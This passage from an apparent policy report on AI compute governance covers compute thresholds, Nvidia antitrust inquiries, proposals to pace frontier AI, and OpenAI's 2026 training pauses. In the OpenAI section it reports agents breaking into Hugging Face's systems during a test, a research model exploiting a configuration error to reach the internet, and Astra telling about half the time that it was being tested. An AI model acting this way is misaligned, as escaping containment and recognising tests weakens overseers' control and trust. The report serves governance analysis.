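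A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

### Does compute measure risk?

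Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The table supports her view. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold and GPT-4 is above it, although Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's index.

Post-training makes compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Turning V3 into R1 cost DeepSeek only about 5% as much as training V3. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model built on Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about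 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Cursor and others could add a great deal of coding skill while staying well under the threshold. Distillation raises a similar problem, because much of the compute behind the copied skill went into another company's model.

A developer can also spend more compute when it runs the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. Without new research, though, a model of GPT-4's ability might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power. Adding inference compute to the total would also be awkward, since the same model would then fall under the rule for one customer and not for another. *Beyond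 Training* (2026) notes that the EU's compute threshold doesn't cover inference.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, because regulators can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. They recommend combining compute with capability tests and the number of users, and they see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

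That defense holds if regulators use the compute threshold only as a sign that a model needs testing and don't assume that models below it are safe. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the previous section came from tests, and a FLOP count wouldn't have predicted them.

### Competition cases

Competition law targets market power, regardless of what a model can do. The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia for years, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. According to *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, the department has asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it pressured customers. It has also asked whether buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI.

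The Groq inquiry concerns a newer kind of deal. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal with Groq, a startup that designs AI chips. Nvidia got access to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer, but Groq remained a separate company. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%* reports that the department is reviewing whether the companies chose this structure to limit antitrust scrutiny.

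| Authority | Subject | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Nvidia's conduct and its Hugging Face purchase | Inquiries open, October 2026 |
| US Department of Justice | Nvidia and Groq | Review open, September 2026 |
| China's market regulator | Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment | Preliminary finding of a violation, September 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report raising concerns, January 2025 |
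| UK Competition and Markets Authority | The same partnerships | Found that none qualified for a merger investigation, 2024 and 2025 |

The British cases depended on whether an investor had gained enough influence over a developer for the deal to count as a merger. That test misses much of what matters here, because Anthropic's suppliers have few votes but a lot of influence over its chip supply. The Federal Trade Commission's staff looked at the contracts and were concerned that the deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud companies, and could give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor.

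Competition law can't do much about the parts of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. Even if a court stopped Nvidia from tying customers to its products, AMD and Google would still need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. A case would help most with the software that ties smaller developers to Nvidia. But antitrust investigations often take years, and Nvidia can replace its leading chip before one ends.

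Antitrust law could also hinder safety agreements. If the leading laboratories agreed to train less, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some forms of coordination on the speed of AI progress are legally difficult and need government support.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In that essay, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks for independent evaluators with employee-like access to each laboratory, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and later an agreement with China. By then, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given capability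 level arrives.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to work on the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. If a laboratory finishes a better model every two or three months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers working with the previous version or an older one.

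*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, the capped share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

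A cap on training chips would slow some feedback loops more than others. A single training step could stay as fast, because a laboratory could give each run the same number of chips and start fewer runs. Experiments would slow most, because laboratories run many in parallel and would have enough chips for fewer at once. Products that learn from users might get more feedback, because the chips no longer used for training would serve more customers. Larsen and Dean's example records how much customer traffic a company trains on, so a regulator could include that in the cap.

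The effect on research as a whole depends on how well people can replace chips. If capabilities research gets 19% of compute instead of 64%, it keeps about 30% of its chips. In the CES formula with equal weights and an unchanged staff, output falls to 60% of its old level if the elasticity of substitution is 2, to 46% if it is 0.5 and to 30% if it is zero. If AI agents did all the work, they would lose chips too, and output would fall to 30% at any elasticity.

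Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think that is enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to spend the year on a more durable agreement.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting results instead of chips. Laboratories would agree not to push a model's perplexity, its uncertainty about the next token, below a set level until they could monitor the model properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's scale and that newer models score below 0.8. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't track performance on the tasks people care about. Better reasoning can also raise a model's ability without changing its score, so a perplexity limit would miss those gains, as a limit on pre-training compute would.

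In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much stricter plan, a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, co-author Wesley Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps ten years. The inference-only chips could be built to run only approved models. They could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but a developer would need other chips to train a model on the results.

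### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

The best evidence on how safety work affects development speed when a company has chips available comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Soon afterward, OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of cyber ability defined in the company's safety rules.

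According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first paused inference in its research clusters for frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer and used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. The largest run started again on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

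OpenAI attributes the delays to security, monitoring and alignment work, and doesn't mention a shortage of chips. Two weeks is a long time in this part of development, since a system that finishes MLPerf's reinforcement learning test in 23 minutes could run it almost 900 times in that period. Faster chips could have helped with the test runs, but engineers still had to isolate each kind of work from the internet and decide when the evidence was good enough.

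Monitoring also takes up chips permanently. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, so a fixed stock of chips does about 17% less useful work. Moving from GB300 to Rubin, which was 1.4 times as fast in the MLPerf reinforcement learning test, would more than make up for that, but it wouldn't shorten the time staff need to review alerts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and if staff can't rule out a serious violation in the next 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

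*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

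All of this comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which don't include the number of chips that sat idle. Safety review did set the pace for several weeks, but OpenAI controlled the review and decided when to resume. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

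### Cheating, rivals and idle chips

A cap on research compute works only if somebody can check it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every slowdown plan has this problem, including rules about waiting periods, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland proposes a log of every job that records its chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could report 15% and use 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

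Hiding a whole frontier project would be harder than hiding a small one. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, argues that training a model well beyond today's would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and their owner would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else. Small projects could escape notice, and s1 shows how much a small project can add to an existing model.

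Access for inspectors is uncertain too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promise of embedded evaluators but says laboratories have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming their risk reports.

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and staff to competitors that don't. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's August decision to slow Astra's release may have been the first time a leading laboratory slowed one of its own models over cyber risks.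 A law would bind all American companies at once, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to shrink the American lead, though the lead would probably survive. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American frontier would leave Chinese developers less to copy. By the lag formula in the previous section, a developer whose compute falls by a factor of 3.4 drops back about five months if effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year. That would use up most of the current lead if China didn't slow down too. The formula also leaves out slower progress in American algorithms, which would shrink the lead further over time.

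Holding back releases carries less risk of losing the lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to copy. It also does less to slow AI, because experiments inside the laboratory would continue at full speed. Elon Musk backed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

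Idle chips are the most visible cost of a short pause, but probably one of the smaller ones. At $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 H100s unused for two weeks wastes about $67 million, roughly 15 hours of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. A pause lasting years would cost far more, because developers owe minimum payments under contracts that run into the 2030s. Larsen and Dean avoid most of this cost by moving the chips to paying customers. Their 51% for serving is close to the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to serving in 2025, so a company can operate that way as long as customers keep buying.
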